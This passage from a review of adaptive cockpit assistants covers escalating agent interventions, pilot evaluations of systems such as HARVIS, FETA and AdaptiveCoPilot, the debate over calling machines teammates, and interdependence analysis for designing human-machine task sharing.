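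The agent may intervene if the crew has neglected a task, if it predicts a workload peak, or if something critical happens, such as a system failure. It first checks whether the crew is already dealing with the problem. If not, it simulates whether they could cope with the problem on top of their other work. If they could, it only draws their attention to it with a message on the display. Otherwise, it simplifies the work, for instance by offering a solution at the press of a button or by automating more of a task. It takes over a task completely only if the crew cannot handle it and the risk is high.

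In one simulated mission, a helicopter pilot took off from a landing zone as enemy troops approached. The helicopter was heavily loaded and the route turned sharply, so the pilot was busy flying and working out where the helicopter was. The pilot had not yet done two of the three steps on the post-take-off checklist, including switching on the electronic defences, and the agent completed both. On a scale from 1 to 7, the pilot rated the intervention 6 for supportiveness and timing but 5 for the clarity of the agent's strategy.

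Brand and Schulte went through 45 interventions with the military helicopter pilots who had experienced them:

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of intervention suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They clearly understood the type of intervention | 78% |
| The agent gave too little support | 14% |
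| The agent took away too much work | 11% |

These 45 ratings are good, but they are not independent, because a small number of pilots gave all of them. Brand and Schulte call the study exploratory and did not compare different versions of the system. The events themselves are more persuasive, because the agent prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by extending the landing gear just before touchdown. The crew might have remembered the gear without the agent, or might have been less careful because they relied on it. Even so, a landing with the wheels up is a clear failure, whatever anyone thinks of the software.

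In *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System*, Heilemann and Schulte applied a similar sequence of hint, simplification and take-over to planning for several uncrewed aircraft, again with German Air Force pilots. Testing the steps separately is worthwhile because a pilot can ignore a bad hint but may have to notice and undo a bad take-over.

### Better decisions or less work?

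Results are more mixed in trials that compare pilots with and without an assistant. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, review about a dozen assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers, including several they helped to develop. One of them, HARVIS, monitors an airliner's approach and suggests a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) if the speed, flight path or configuration is too far from what it should be. Seven professional pilots flew simulated approaches with and without it. HARVIS made their go-around decisions significantly more accurate and timely but did not significantly reduce their overall workload, though an experiment with seven pilots could have missed a modest reduction.

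The Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA) is close to a pure test of Onken's first requirement. It compares where a pilot looks with the scanning patterns of sixteen experienced airline pilots, and a voice says something like "check speed" if the pilot has neglected an instrument for too long. In a trial with five professional pilots, it redirected their gaze. It slightly increased their workload and their deviations from the correct speed in easy scenarios, but tended to improve their heading accuracy and situational awareness in harder ones.

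These results support Onken's first requirement better than his second. An assistant can get a pilot to look at the right thing or make a better decision without reducing the pilot's workload. Pilots have to listen to the advice and judge it, which may be worth the effort only when they would otherwise have missed something. The results therefore favour an assistant that is usually silent.

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated cockpits. Causse and colleagues describe AdaptiveCoPilot, by Wen and colleagues, which estimates a pilot's mental workload from brain activity, measured by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. A language model then adjusts how much guidance the pilot gets and whether it comes as text, sound or images. Eight licensed pilots carried out preflight procedures in a virtual-reality cockpit with this system, with a baseline version and with randomly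 chosen feedback. With the adaptive version, they finished faster and spent more of their time in what the researchers considered the best mental states for memory and perception.

The random condition makes this a better experiment than most in the field, because it helps separate the effect of well-chosen guidance from the effect of simply varying the guidance. The result for mental states is somewhat circular, since the system chose its guidance using the same kind of brain measurements. The faster times do not have this problem. But the trial covered preflight checks, which happen on the ground, and did not test whether a language model would be a good partner in an emergency.

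Airlines and manufacturers also want a machine partner so that they can fly with one pilot instead of two. In a simulator experiment described in DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), 14 airline pilots tried a virtual co-pilot on board and a human co-pilot working remotely. Project leader Christian Niermann sees great potential for reducing the workload of today's crews, but the researchers also assessed whether one pilot could fly alone. DLR (2025) has since tested a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots. In another study, DLR (2025) had pilots use an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing that follows their radio calls with ground controllers and helps with clearances.

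Adding a machine partner to a crew of two may well give the pilots less to do. But if the machine replaces one of them, the remaining pilot loses a colleague and has to supervise or work with the machine. The remedy would then cause the 2009 circle to repeat. A fair trial of single-pilot flight would compare one pilot and a machine partner with the two-pilot crew they would replace, not with one pilot alone.

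### Is it a teammate?

Lenz and Onken hoped for an "electronic crewmember" with human cognitive abilities but without human deficiencies. Critics such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman think that such language overstates what machines do. Shneiderman prefers to see them as powerful tools that people control and are responsible for. Unlike a human first officer, an agent does not share the danger of the flight and cannot be blamed for a bad decision. A first officer may also tell the captain that the mission is a mistake, whereas under the Munich group's own 2016 rules, an agent may not question the objective.

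The Munich group can reply that "partner" describes a role, which an agent can fill without loyalty or fear. Comparing the agent to a human colleague also gives designers useful ideas. For example, Brand and Schulte's agent uses a synthetic voice to announce when it takes over a task, as a colleague would. This is a reasonable defence of the word as a guide for engineers, but a poor reason to use it with pilots, who may expect a teammate to understand things that are not in its task model.

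A second objection is that the supervisor has to monitor the partner too. A commander with three uncrewed aircraft and an assistant must keep track of four agents, and the assistant can also be wrong. In about ten of Brand and Schulte's 45 cases, pilots did not clearly understand what type of intervention the assistant was making. In a separate study, pilots complained that a version of HARVIS that suggested new routes sometimes displayed too much data, which increased their workload.

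The University of the Bundeswehr Munich group's agent leaves the crew alone for as long as possible. The group expects that interventions that escalate with urgency will keep the pilot actively involved. Better information can also reduce unnecessary interruptions. According to Causse and colleagues, Schwerd and Schulte improved on FETA by checking the flight data for any reason for concern before alerting a pilot who had not looked at an instrument. This substantially reduced unnecessary alerts, and the system could still detect inadequate monitoring.

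The drawback of this restraint is that pilots can't tell whether the assistant is silent because all is well or because it has missed a problem. This matters little if they keep checking everything themselves, but pilots who take silence as reassurance have stopped monitoring part of the flight. The HARVIS researchers identified this kind of complacency as a risk.

### Designing task by task

Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues developed a method that does not require designers to decide whether a machine is a tool or a partner. In interdependence analysis, the designer breaks the job into tasks and lists the abilities that each one requires. For each ability, the designer then rates whoever might do the work and whoever might help, using four colours:

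| Colour | Performer | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it alone, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute but needs help | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A pilot would be rated yellow for extending the landing gear, because pilots occasionally forget. An agent that can detect the gear's position would be rated yellow as a helper. The designer would then consider what each needs from the other. The agent must be able to tell that the aircraft is about to land. The pilot must be able to see that the agent has lowered the gear, predict that it will, and stop it if necessary. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability.

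The disagreement over CAMA matters much less under this method. CAMA would be the performer and the pilot the helper for planning a route around missile sites, and the roles would be reversed for following air traffic instructions. The method also allows for help in either direction, which fits Billings's principle of mutual monitoring.

Its ratings depend on how well the designer knows the job, and the tables can become very long. Brand and Schulte's agent intervened in 37 types of task, and each would need several rows. The colours also show what people and machines can do but not who is allowed to change the destination. For that, a designer would still need something like the Munich group's distinction between the operating force and its supporting means.
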